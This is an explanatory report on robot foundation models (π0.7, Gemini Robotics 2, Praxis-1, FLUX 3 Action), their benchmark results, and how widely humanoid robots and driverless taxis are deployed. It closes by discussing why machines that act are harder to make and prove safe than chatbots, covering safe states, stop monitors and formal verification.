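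The action expert uses the same method as the video generators described earlier, but produces motor commands instead of pixels. It starts from random commands and removes the noise in five steps. A network trained only to minimise its average error would average demonstrations that differ. If half of the operators went around a jug on the left and half on the right, the average movement would go straight into the jug. A network that removes noise can produce a movement that goes around one side or the other.

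Training still includes next-token prediction. Ai and colleagues convert the recorded movements into tokens and train the backbone to predict them. They also keep the action expert's errors from changing the backbone, because this makes training more stable.

The overall aim is to maximise the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where a is the recorded action chunk, o is what the robot had observed and C is the prompt. This rewards the model for doing what the recording did. Nothing in it measures whether the plates stayed on the table.

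### Learning from bad demonstrations

Imitation normally requires good examples, so developers often throw away slow or clumsy recordings. Physical Intelligence kept them, including failures, and described each one in the prompt. Besides the task and the current step, the prompt includes the recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

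Ai and colleagues tested these labels by sorting their laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed, then training models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of them, with and without the labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while those trained without labels could get worse with more data.

A label describes how a recording turned out, and an unwise action can turn out well. Suppose operators reached straight past a jug in half of the recordings, which went well 60% of the time, and went around it in the other half, which went well 90% of the time. Of the recordings without a mistake, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 40% show the risky reach. A model that imitates the mistake-free recordings will therefore reach straight past the jug 40% of the time.

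For difficult tasks, Ai and colleagues strengthen the labels with a method called guidance. It favours actions that are more common with good labels than without them, roughly according to

guided π(a) ∝ π(a | good labels) × ( π(a | good labels) / π(a | no labels) )ᵝ

They set β between 1.3 and 2.2. With β = 2, the share of risky reaches in the example falls from 40% to about 23%. A planner with an accurate world model would compare the two reaches and go around the jug every time.

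π0.7 can also receive a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate network generates this subgoal image from the current camera images and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". Ai and colleagues call it a "lightweight world model", though it has 14 billion parameters, almost three times as many as π0.7 itself. It takes 1.25 seconds to produce a set of images on four data-centre processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

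This network takes an instruction as input, not a motor command, so it is not a world model in the strict sense. Because it learned from the final frames of recorded steps, it shows what the scene should look like once the robot has opened the fridge. It cannot predict what would happen if the robot's elbow hit the plates.

### Unfamiliar robots, instructions and appliances

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding data on a small, light robot with two arms. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had no folding data for these arms. With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, whereas operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper.

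For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control, three times each, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of practice with robots, but had never folded a shirt with this one and got no warm-up. The model therefore matched experts' first attempts rather than their practised performance. With only thirty attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

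Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

The researchers also tested whether π0.7 follows instructions that contradict its training recordings, since robot policies often ignore the instruction and do what people usually did in that scene. In one test, the robot had to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin. In another, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had only collected recordings of the reverse. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both tests, but it needed the subgoal images for the second. This is good evidence that the instruction affects what the robot does, at least for the kinds of conflict the researchers tested.

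The best-known demonstration is a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but could not finish it from a single instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those spoken steps to train a model that gives them automatically, so the robot could do the task without a person's help. This training needed no new recordings of movements.

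It is less clear how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, which it considers quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that an arm in the DROID video opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data it is hard to say which tasks are truly new, but they argue that recombining familiar skills is useful either way. That is reasonable for a customer who only needs this task done, but a test on a task that resembles the training data is weak evidence of how the robot will handle one that doesn't.

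### Gemini Robotics 2: a reasoning model and an action model

A network that produces movements several times a second has little time for planning. Google DeepMind therefore divides the work between two models, introduced on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model, handles conversation with the user, plans the steps, calls the action model for each one and checks whether it worked. The action model, Gemini Robotics 2, is a VLA that turns each step into motor commands.

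In Parada's example, a person asks the humanoid robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The reasoning model can track tasks that last several minutes, retry failed steps and coordinate several robots. Google uses a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic to test whether the model refuses unsafe actions.

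charlottexia gives a practical reason for this division. With current computers, one model can hardly hold knowledge from the whole internet and also control a robot 200 times a second. The upper level can also work with many robot bodies, while engineers retrain only the lower one. The drawback is that information gets lost between the two models. If the reasoning model says "pick up the glass" and leaves out that it is cracked, the action model has to notice the crack itself.

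Robot hands are a harder test than grippers. All the robot arms in Ai and colleagues' experiments had simple grippers with two parallel jaws. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a five-fingered hand with 22 separate joint movements, and Parada writes that it can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. She gives no success rates for these tasks and says her team is still working towards human levels of precision and speed. She also says that a smaller version, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples, but she doesn't say how often it then succeeds. These demonstrations show that the robot can do the tasks at least sometimes, but they are weak evidence that it can do them reliably.

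### World-action models: Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action

For a world-action model, let v be the coming video, a the coming motor commands, o what the robot has observed and g the instruction. The model learns the joint probability of v and a, which we can split into two factors:

p(v, a | o, g) = p(v | o, g) × p(a | v, o, g)

The first factor describes how a scene changes as somebody carries out the task. A model can learn much of this from ordinary video, which contains no motor commands. The second describes which commands would produce that video on a particular robot. Learning it requires robot data but should be easier, because the video already shows where everything goes. Ai and colleagues found the same with π0.7, which trained much faster when they gave it images of the future. This is the main reason to expect video to make up for scarce robot data.

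The joint probability describes what usually happens when people carry out an instruction. To compare two ways of reaching for a glass, a planner needs the probability of v given do(a), which recordings alone may not be enough to estimate, as the warehouse example showed. A world-action model that generates one future and acts on it doesn't compare alternative actions.

The video company Runway presented its 27-billion-parameter model Praxis-1 in September 2026 and released it in November. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports that Runway trained models on up to 1,000 hours of video, fine-tuned them to control a robot, and measured how far from its target the robot placed an object. Over 93 pairs of tests, the average error was 16.1 cm after training on web video and 16.0 cm after training on video of teleoperated robots.

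This suggests that cheap web video can replace expensive robot video in the first stage of training. But according to the Korean analysis *Runway Praxis-1* (2026) of the same results, increasing the amount of video from 10 to 1,000 hours reduced the error only from about 18 cm to 16 cm. An error of 16 cm is about twice the width of a glass, so the robot was still far from being able to set a table.

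Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the released model succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks, after fine-tuning on data from Google's RT-1 robot, which was absent from its earlier training. The original RT-1 policy, from 2022, succeeded in 52.4%. O'Shei's *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (2026) describes a test with a real robot. The company Noble Machines gave Praxis-1 thirty minutes of examples of handling planks, after which it cleared a messy pile six times out of ten. If that means ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. Runway also shows the robot handling cloth, clutter and clear plastic, but only in videos.

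Generating video takes a lot of computing, and robots can't wait. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a smaller world-action model with 7 billion parameters. The company first trained a model on video, images and sound, then on video and actions together, and finally on data from the robot it was to control. To speed it up, the company trained versions that need less computation per prediction. On a fast data-centre processor they compare as follows with the VLA π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence:

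| Model | Computing time per second of motion | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.150 s | 36.8% |
| FLUX 3 Action, more accurate version | 0.048 s | 42.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action, fastest version | 0.015 s | 37.9% |
| π0.5 | 0.032 s | 28.0% |

FLUX 3 Action predicts 2.13 seconds of motion at a time, while π0.5 predicts one second. The more accurate version of FLUX 3 Action therefore needs about 0.10 seconds for each prediction, compared with 0.03 for π0.5. A robot that carried out all 2.13 seconds before looking again would save computing time, but it would keep reaching for a glass that someone had just picked up.

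### Which design does better on shared tests?

Companies choose their own tasks for most tests, so the results above are hard to compare. Two shared benchmarks help. One of them, RoboArena, uses real robots in different laboratories. Evaluators give two policies the same task without knowing which is which, then judge which did better. RoboArena uses these judgments to calculate Elo scores, as in chess, which rank the policies but do not show how often any of them succeeds. It works only with the DROID robot and covers few kinds of task. charlottexia writes that RoboArena's standings have kept shifting between VLAs and world models.

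RoboLab-120 runs 120 tasks in simulation, at least ten times each. Nvidia, which maintains it, says that its rankings correlate strongly with those from RoboArena. These are selected results from the standings on 5 December 2026:

| Rank | System | Design | Success | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 3,000 |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 1,200 |
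| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 1,200 |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | World-action model | 46.2% | 1,200 |
| 6 | FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 42.9% | 1,200 |
| 8 | Cosmos 3 Nano | World-action model | 36.8% | 1,200 |
| 11 | π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 1,200 |
| 12 | DreamZero | World-action model | 25.7% | 1,200 |

Neither π0.7 nor Gemini Robotics 2 is in the standings. Runway correctly says that Praxis-1 beats every VLA with openly available weights, but BiMind v0.5 scored slightly higher. The gap is 35 episodes out of 1,200, which could easily be chance. Praxis-1 was ahead on the most complex tasks, 40% to 32%, but those figures come from only 170 episodes each.

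Nvidia's DreamZero shows why readers should be cautious about developers' own comparisons. charlottexia cites a result in which it did twice as well as the best open VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places, but it scored slightly below π0.5 on RoboLab-120.

### Language models that control robots with tools

The two highest-ranked systems are agents built around language models, not VLAs or world-action models. The leader succeeded almost twice as often as Praxis-1. Part of the lead may come from better sensors, because AMP1 receives depth measurements and Praxis-1 does not. But Cosmic, which has a different design, also receives depth measurements and reached only 42.3%.

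These agents usually control a robot by writing programs or calling ready-made functions, for example to find an object or move the gripper to a point. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) tested a general-purpose agent without demonstrations or robotics training. After one round of human feedback, the agent succeeded in 88.2% of attempts on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark.

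These agents depend heavily on the functions they can call. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes tests of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on seven manipulation tasks. Without high-level functions, even the best failed at most of the tasks. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separately trained controller. It also reports that newer models have improved considerably at direct control.

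LeCun's claim that language systems are completely helpless in the physical world is therefore hard to maintain for language models connected to tools, though it is closer to the truth for a language model without them. In the successful systems, the knowledge of how to move comes largely from a trained controller or an engineer's code, and the language model decides how to use it.

### Data and design

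According to charlottexia, Physical Intelligence bet for some time that world models would generalise far better than VLAs. They did at first, but the company's own VLA caught up as it received more data. charlottexia gives no figures, so it isn't clear how large the lead was or how much data the VLA needed to catch up.

Similarly, on RoboLab-120, FLUX 3 Action led with 42.9% when Black Forest Labs released it in September, while the best VLA, BiMind v0.1, had 33.3%. By December, BiMind v0.5 had reached 49.2%. The scores don't show whether BiMind improved because of more data, a better design or its slightly larger network.

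Video may be most useful when combined with plenty of robot data. charlottexia describes work that the roboticist Chelsea Finn presented in 2026, in which adding video of people nearly doubled a robot's success in new situations, but only once the robot data were diverse enough.

Most of these systems now combine the approaches. π0.7 has a language model as its backbone and gets subgoal images from an image generator. Cosmos 3 joins a next-token predictor to a video generator, and two other systems on RoboLab-120 combine a vision-language model with a world-action model. Black Forest Labs paired FLUX 3 Action with large reasoning models and reports up to 54% more successes per dollar from such combinations. These systems are evidence for adding world models to language models or building on top of them, but not for replacing language models, because none of them shows that a robot can understand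 what people ask for without one.

GEN-1 comes closer to a replacement, since Generalist trained about 99% of its parameters from scratch. charlottexia classes it as neither a VLA nor a world model, so even if it overtook the others, that would mainly support collecting more data on physical interaction. Generalist says some tasks need success rates above 99% before a robot is useful in real settings. The best system on RoboLab-120 still fails about one attempt in seven.

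## How widely are robots and driverless vehicles used, and how reliable are they?

Most robots at work today do not use the kinds of model tested on RoboLab-120. A conventional industrial robot is usually an arm that repeats movements an engineer has programmed, in a place where every part arrives in the same position. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts these robots every year. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories had 5 million in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and IFR expects another 655,000 installations in 2026.

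Warehouse robots are mostly vehicles that carry shelves, boxes or pallets. IFR (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 117,000 transport and logistics robots in 2025, almost half of all professional service robots. This is only a rough estimate of the number shipped to warehouses, because some of these robots carry goods elsewhere, such as in hospitals.

### Humanoids

Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The nine-month total of more than 38,000 is about 6% of the number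 of industrial robots that factories install in a year.

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half. The American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). Tesla did not start building its Optimus robot on a production line until this autumn.

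Nobody has an exact count, and researchers disagree even more about what the robots do. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collected three counts for the first half of 2026, and Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, gives a fourth, from the research firm IDC:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | What buyers use them for |
|---|---|---|
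| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | Over 70% industrial and commercial |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 13% manufacturing, 5% warehouses, about 19% service and guidance, the rest mainly performances, data production and research |
| IDC | Close to 25,000 | About 30% real-world work |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | No breakdown |

The 70% figure comes from TechNode (2026), which gives the same total as Smart Analytics Global. That percentage seems to contradict IDC's 30%, but "commercial" may include robots that perform at events for a fee. Counterpoint says companies in China widely rent out AgiBot's X series for entertainment.

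Counterpoint's shares imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, some of them only for trials. IDC's broader category of real-world work comes to about 7,500, a large increase on the roughly 3,000 that its figures imply for the whole of 2025. In April, IDC (2026) wrote that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. According to Eastmoney, the growth in the third quarter came mostly from parks, shops and other public places, so it is weak evidence about factory work.

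The best-documented robot jobs are narrow. Sellers reports that Digit, a robot from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit's other customers include Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories. Robots from another company, Figure, spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts before Figure retired them. Sellers notes that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area, and that 100,000 totes is not many for a large distribution centre.

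GXO has also made one of the largest announcements, agreeing with the robot maker Apptronik in November 2026 to work towards using up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. This is not a firm order, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The companies will first run trials in working warehouses, starting in 2027, and assess each use against targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027.

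The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoids into production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Such forecasts change quickly, though. Between April and October, IDC raised its forecast for shipments in 2030 from more than 510,000 to more than 750,000.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. It had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly hopes to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in under three months (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

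*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities. In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. The following September, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

People are willing to use Waymo's service, but it is not yet a proven business. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California, Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove that quarter.

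In China, the technology company Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026) reports that it was present in 30 cities by October, but this includes places where it is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. Waymo's cars drove about 54 million kilometres (33.3 million miles) in California alone.

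Apollo Go's progress is hard to judge from what Baidu publishes. Fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter, but Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) points out that Baidu gave no fleet size, rides per car or revenue for the city. The increase could therefore come from more cars, busier cars or both.

Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, was most successful in Wuhan. Baidu said in August 2025 that the income from each car there covered its direct operating costs. In late March 2026, many of the cars in Wuhan stopped abnormally, and Apollo Go suspended paid rides across the city. Service gradually returned to some areas after months of corrections. In November, Apollo Go was still running road tests in one district to prepare to resume paid rides in stages.

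### Why success per attempt is the wrong unit

Researchers usually report the percentage of attempts in which a robot succeeds. This percentage is useful for comparing two models on the same task, but a job consists of many steps. LeCun's calculation of how errors accumulate in language models applies here too. If a robot completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it finishes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step job without an error about 60% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs without an error, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

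As with language models, this leaves out recovery. If a robot notices and corrects a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P(no uncorrected errors) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

A robot with p = 0.99 that corrects nine out of ten errors finishes the 50-step job about 95% of the time, as does one that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none. Learning to pick up dropped towels could therefore help a robot as much as learning to drop fewer, but it would help less with glasses, which can break when dropped.

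An employer also needs to know how much human work the remaining errors cause. Suppose a robot moves one tote every 30 seconds, and a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure. At 80% success, about the rate at which π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar arms, the robot needs help every two and a half minutes of work. One person could look after only one or two robots, which would save hardly any labour. At 98%, the robot works for 25 minutes between failures, and one person could look after about a dozen. At 99.9%, it works for more than eight hours between failures, and one person could look after about 250.

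In practice, errors are not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult jobs, for example because of one badly packed pallet, more jobs will finish without an error than the formula predicts. But robots that share software can fail together, as the cars in Wuhan did, and a supervisor who can deal with one stopped machine every few minutes cannot deal with 100 at once.

### How often people step in

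Three figures would show how reliable a robot is at work: how often a person intervenes, how much of the time a person controls it remotely, and how often it recovers from errors by itself. Totals such as 100,000 totes or 90,000 metal parts handled don't measure any of these, because a robot could reach the same total with an employee correcting it every few minutes.

In a filing with the US financial regulator, Agility said that its Digit robot moved about 25,000 totes at sites of the manufacturer Schaeffler with roughly 98% operational accuracy. If that is the share of totes that Digit handled correctly, about 500 went wrong. It is unclear from the percentage who corrected these errors or how long the corrections took. Employers pay about $500,000 to try Digit in their own buildings, so it matters to them whether a correction takes two minutes or twenty.

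Much better data are available for Waymo, because the California Public Utilities Commission publishes data on its service. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California stopped and got help from its remote staff 161,824 times, according to Hubbard. That is more than once a minute, or about 4 times for every 100 rides. The rate per mile is more informative, because the cars had no passenger for almost half the miles. It was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drove 12,000 miles a year would need help about 60 times.

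The average passenger ride was 4.25 miles. If cars need help equally often with and without passengers, about one ride in 50 includes such a stop. This is already good enough for a taxi service, as long as someone is available to help. But the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars had not become noticeably more independent. If the rate stays the same, Waymo will need about five times as much remote help when its fleet drives five times as far.

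The number of stops doesn't measure danger, because a car that asks for help when it cannot interpret a blocked lane may be behaving more safely than one that guesses. The figures also don't show how long each stop lasted or whether the car blocked traffic while it waited.

### Why robots are behind AI for text and code

AI has advanced much further on computer work than on physical work. Agents built on language models complete long and varied programming tasks, while the humanoid robots with the best commercial records move totes and load sheet metal. Researchers and companies attribute this gap mainly to a shortage of data, the difficulty of building robots, robots' poor sense of touch and the serious consequences of errors.

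The shortage of data is the explanation with the most direct support, and buyers are spending money to reduce it. Counterpoint lists data production among the main uses of humanoids, and IDC counts government data-collection centres among the buyers. But plenty of data has not been enough to make a machine independent. Waymo's cars still request help, although the company had given more than 20 million rides by February.

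Hardware explains part of the delay, though companies can probably build enough robots. Humanoids sold for an average of about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, and most did not go into productive work, so buyers lack robots that can do useful jobs. The quality of the hardware may be a bigger constraint than the supply. When expert operators controlled the unfamiliar arms in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, they failed about as often as π0.7 did. A better model might therefore not be enough without better arms, hands or controls, although the operators would probably have improved with practice.

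The evidence about touch is more indirect. When Nam and colleagues gave predictors the exact positions of all objects, the predictors' errors often still rose sharply for new goals that involved contact. Driverless taxis are also further along than humanoids, which may be because a taxi has to avoid touching things, while a warehouse robot has to handle them. But Waymo has also had far more money than most robot makers, including $16 billion from investors in February alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to touch rather than spending.

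The consequences of errors clearly slow the spread of driverless taxis. After the failure in Wuhan, regulators told companies to inspect their own operations, and several companies expanded more slowly, according to a Caixin report cited by Huxiu. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months this year, and its rides in California fell over the summer. A software company, by contrast, can usually restore the previous version of a faulty program without suspending its whole service.

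For humanoids, performance and price seem to matter at least as much as the consequences of errors. Gartner analyst Abdil Tunca says humanoids are far from meeting expectations for versatility and cost-effectiveness, and Gartner expects purpose-built robots on wheels to do better in busy warehouses for now. Testing also seems to take time. GXO started working with Apptronik in 2024, and its first deployment under their new agreement is still about a year away, even if every trial succeeds.

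## Why is a machine that acts harder to assure than a system that only answers?

Suppose a worker is kneeling behind a pallet in a warehouse aisle. A supervisor asks a chatbot connected to the warehouse cameras whether the aisle is empty, and it wrongly answers yes. In another warehouse, a mobile robot makes the same mistake with a similar image and drives into the aisle. The two systems might use the same neural network, but engineers need much more evidence before they can trust the robot.

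### The same mistake in a chatbot and a robot

The chatbot's mistake can hurt someone only if a person fails to catch it. If the chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and supervisors catch nine errors out of ten before they send in a forklift, one answer in 10,000 leads to a dangerous decision. Supervisors catch fewer errors if they get used to correct answers and stop checking. But the robot, moving at 2 metres per second, covers 10 metres in five seconds, and nobody reviews its conclusion in that time.

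The chatbot can also correct a wrong answer in its next message, as long as the supervisor has not yet acted on it, but a robot cannot undo an injury. Chatbot developers can therefore release a product, collect its wrong answers and improve it, while robot developers have to find the worst mistakes before they happen.

Engineers can rerun the chatbot on a saved copy of the image and question it received, but they cannot recreate the robot's situation as exactly. The robot's behaviour depends on continuous quantities such as its position, the weight of its load and the grip of the floor, and its sensors measure some of these poorly or not at all. A difference of a few centimetres may determine whether the worker's boot is visible past the pallet.

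The robot also wears out. Its lens gets scratched and its brakes weaken, so a robot that passed a test in January may fail the same test in June with identical software. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that physical systems keep changing, whereas a language model trained years ago can still answer questions about quantum mechanics. It adds that the rare failures that matter most may never appear in the training data.

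Unlike the supervisor, who chose to use the chatbot, the kneeling worker did not choose to take part in the robot's decision and may not know that it is coming. In homes, the people at risk include children. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports difficulties listed by Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, including pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. iMerit has a commercial interest in the problem, but most demonstrations do leave these things out.

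Finally, the robot's actions change what it observes next. When it turns into the aisle, its load may block one of its cameras, or the worker may hear it and stand up in its path. A test on recorded images cannot reproduce this, because recordings do not react to the robot. A chatbot's answers also affect its next input, but a person normally chooses that input.

### Safe states

Engineers often protect people from a faulty machine by giving it a safe state, a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone and which it can enter after a fault. A chatbot, for example, can refuse to answer. That can harm someone who urgently needs the answer, but the person can still ask elsewhere. A factory arm can stop, and the simplest way to stop it is to cut its power.

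Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* how much of machine safety relies on cutting the power. They work for Siemens and use one of its emergency stops for ordinary machines as a reference. Two heavy-duty switches disconnect the motors. Engineers can calculate from data on such parts that this pair will fail dangerously 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or about once in 79,000 years. With the button and the controller included, a dangerous failure is expected about once in 15,500 years.

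A walking robot that loses power falls and can hurt somebody. Its safe state is to stand still and balance, which requires energy and working sensors, motors and software. Ding and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes inside a partly enclosed area. When somebody crosses a row of light beams at the open side, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command. Established methods can give failure rates for the beams and the controller, but not for the robot's response, because nobody has determined how often its balancing software fails.

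In one test, the researchers cut the robot's connection to the controller in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all twelve trials.

A sudden stop can make a humanoid robot less safe, because it can disturb the robot's balance more than the software can correct. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down before it can stand still. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a network to predict continually whether the robot could stop without falling or hitting something. If the prediction is bad enough, the robot starts to stop before it reaches a position from which it can't do so safely.

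Sun and colleagues write that catching more than 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety rating. That claim seems too strong. They reached 99.4% in simulation, at a setting where the network also raised a false alarm in 38% of safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the failure rates that certification needs.

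Carmakers use the term "minimum risk condition" for a safe state that a vehicle has to drive to, such as a parked position at the roadside. A car that stops in its lane may block traffic, including ambulances. In March, many of Apollo Go's driverless taxis in Wuhan failed by stopping abnormally. A designer of driverless cars therefore has to specify several safe states and when the car should use each one.

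The robot in aisle 7 has wheels, so it could stop safely almost anywhere. It keeps going because it has no indication that it should stop.

### Broken parts, misjudgements and misunderstood instructions

Functional safety deals with harm from parts that fail. Suppose a loose cable stops the robot's laser scanner from reporting any objects, and the software treats this as an empty aisle. Engineers have good remedies for such faults, such as making the software check that the scanner is working or adding a second scanner. If each scanner fails once in 1,000 trips, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in a million trips.

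But nothing is broken in the original example. The camera took a sharp picture, and the network ran as designed but classified the worker's back as a sack. Engineers call protection against harm that occurs without a malfunction the safety of the intended functionality. Adding a second camera with a copy of the same network would help little, because both copies would probably make the same mistake. If each copy misses one kneeling worker in 1,000 and they always miss the same ones, the robot still misses one in 1,000. A heat sensor might help more, unless the pallet hides the worker from that too.

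A robot can also cause harm by misunderstanding what people want. Suppose the supervisor tells it to clear aisle 7, meaning the empty boxes, and it also removes the barrier that protects the worker. It may have recognised every object correctly and moved without a fault. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot, recommends separate protections for these problems. It suggests a reasoning model to judge whether actions are safe in context, lower-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

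Engineers can reduce misjudgements by limiting a machine to a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain. For the warehouse robot, these might be dry concrete floors, full lighting, speeds up to 2 metres per second, and staff in reflective vests. Google DeepMind's document sets a similar limit by excluding the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control from its evaluation. The company tested the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, so a customer who mounts the arms on a moving base can't rely on those tests.

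Such a limit works only if someone, or the machine itself, notices when conditions no longer meet it, for example when a visitor walks in without a vest. A network can also fail within its domain. The worker in aisle 7 might have been in full light and wearing a vest, but in a posture rare in the training images.

### Learned components and written specifications

Verification works best when the specification is exact. For example, a specification might require a robot's brakes to engage within 50 milliseconds of a stop signal. Engineers can find the code responsible and test it.

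Engineers cannot fully specify how to recognise a person, because nobody can list all the patterns of pixels that show one. "Detect every person" is a clear aim, but they cannot check a network against it directly. The training images take the place of a specification. If few of them show kneeling workers, the network can miss a kneeling worker without violating any written requirement. The engineers then have no faulty line of code to correct. They can add images and retrain the network, but this may change how it responds to other images, so they have to repeat their earlier tests.

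Language models can now write formal specifications, which are precise enough for a computer to check, but they often get the meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that formal translations of ordinary language were usually correct in syntax but much less often in meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics. The proof software accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% faithfully matched the original.

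Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells formal verification, also warn that a theorem can be true but useless. A robot maker might prove that its robot never enters an aisle marked as occupied on its map. If the map wrongly marks an occupied aisle as empty, the robot could still enter it and cause an accident, even though the proof is correct.

### Proofs about code and proofs about robots

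Formal verification has become much more practical for ordinary code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Anthropic and Theorem started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. They turned these tests into theorems stating that the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

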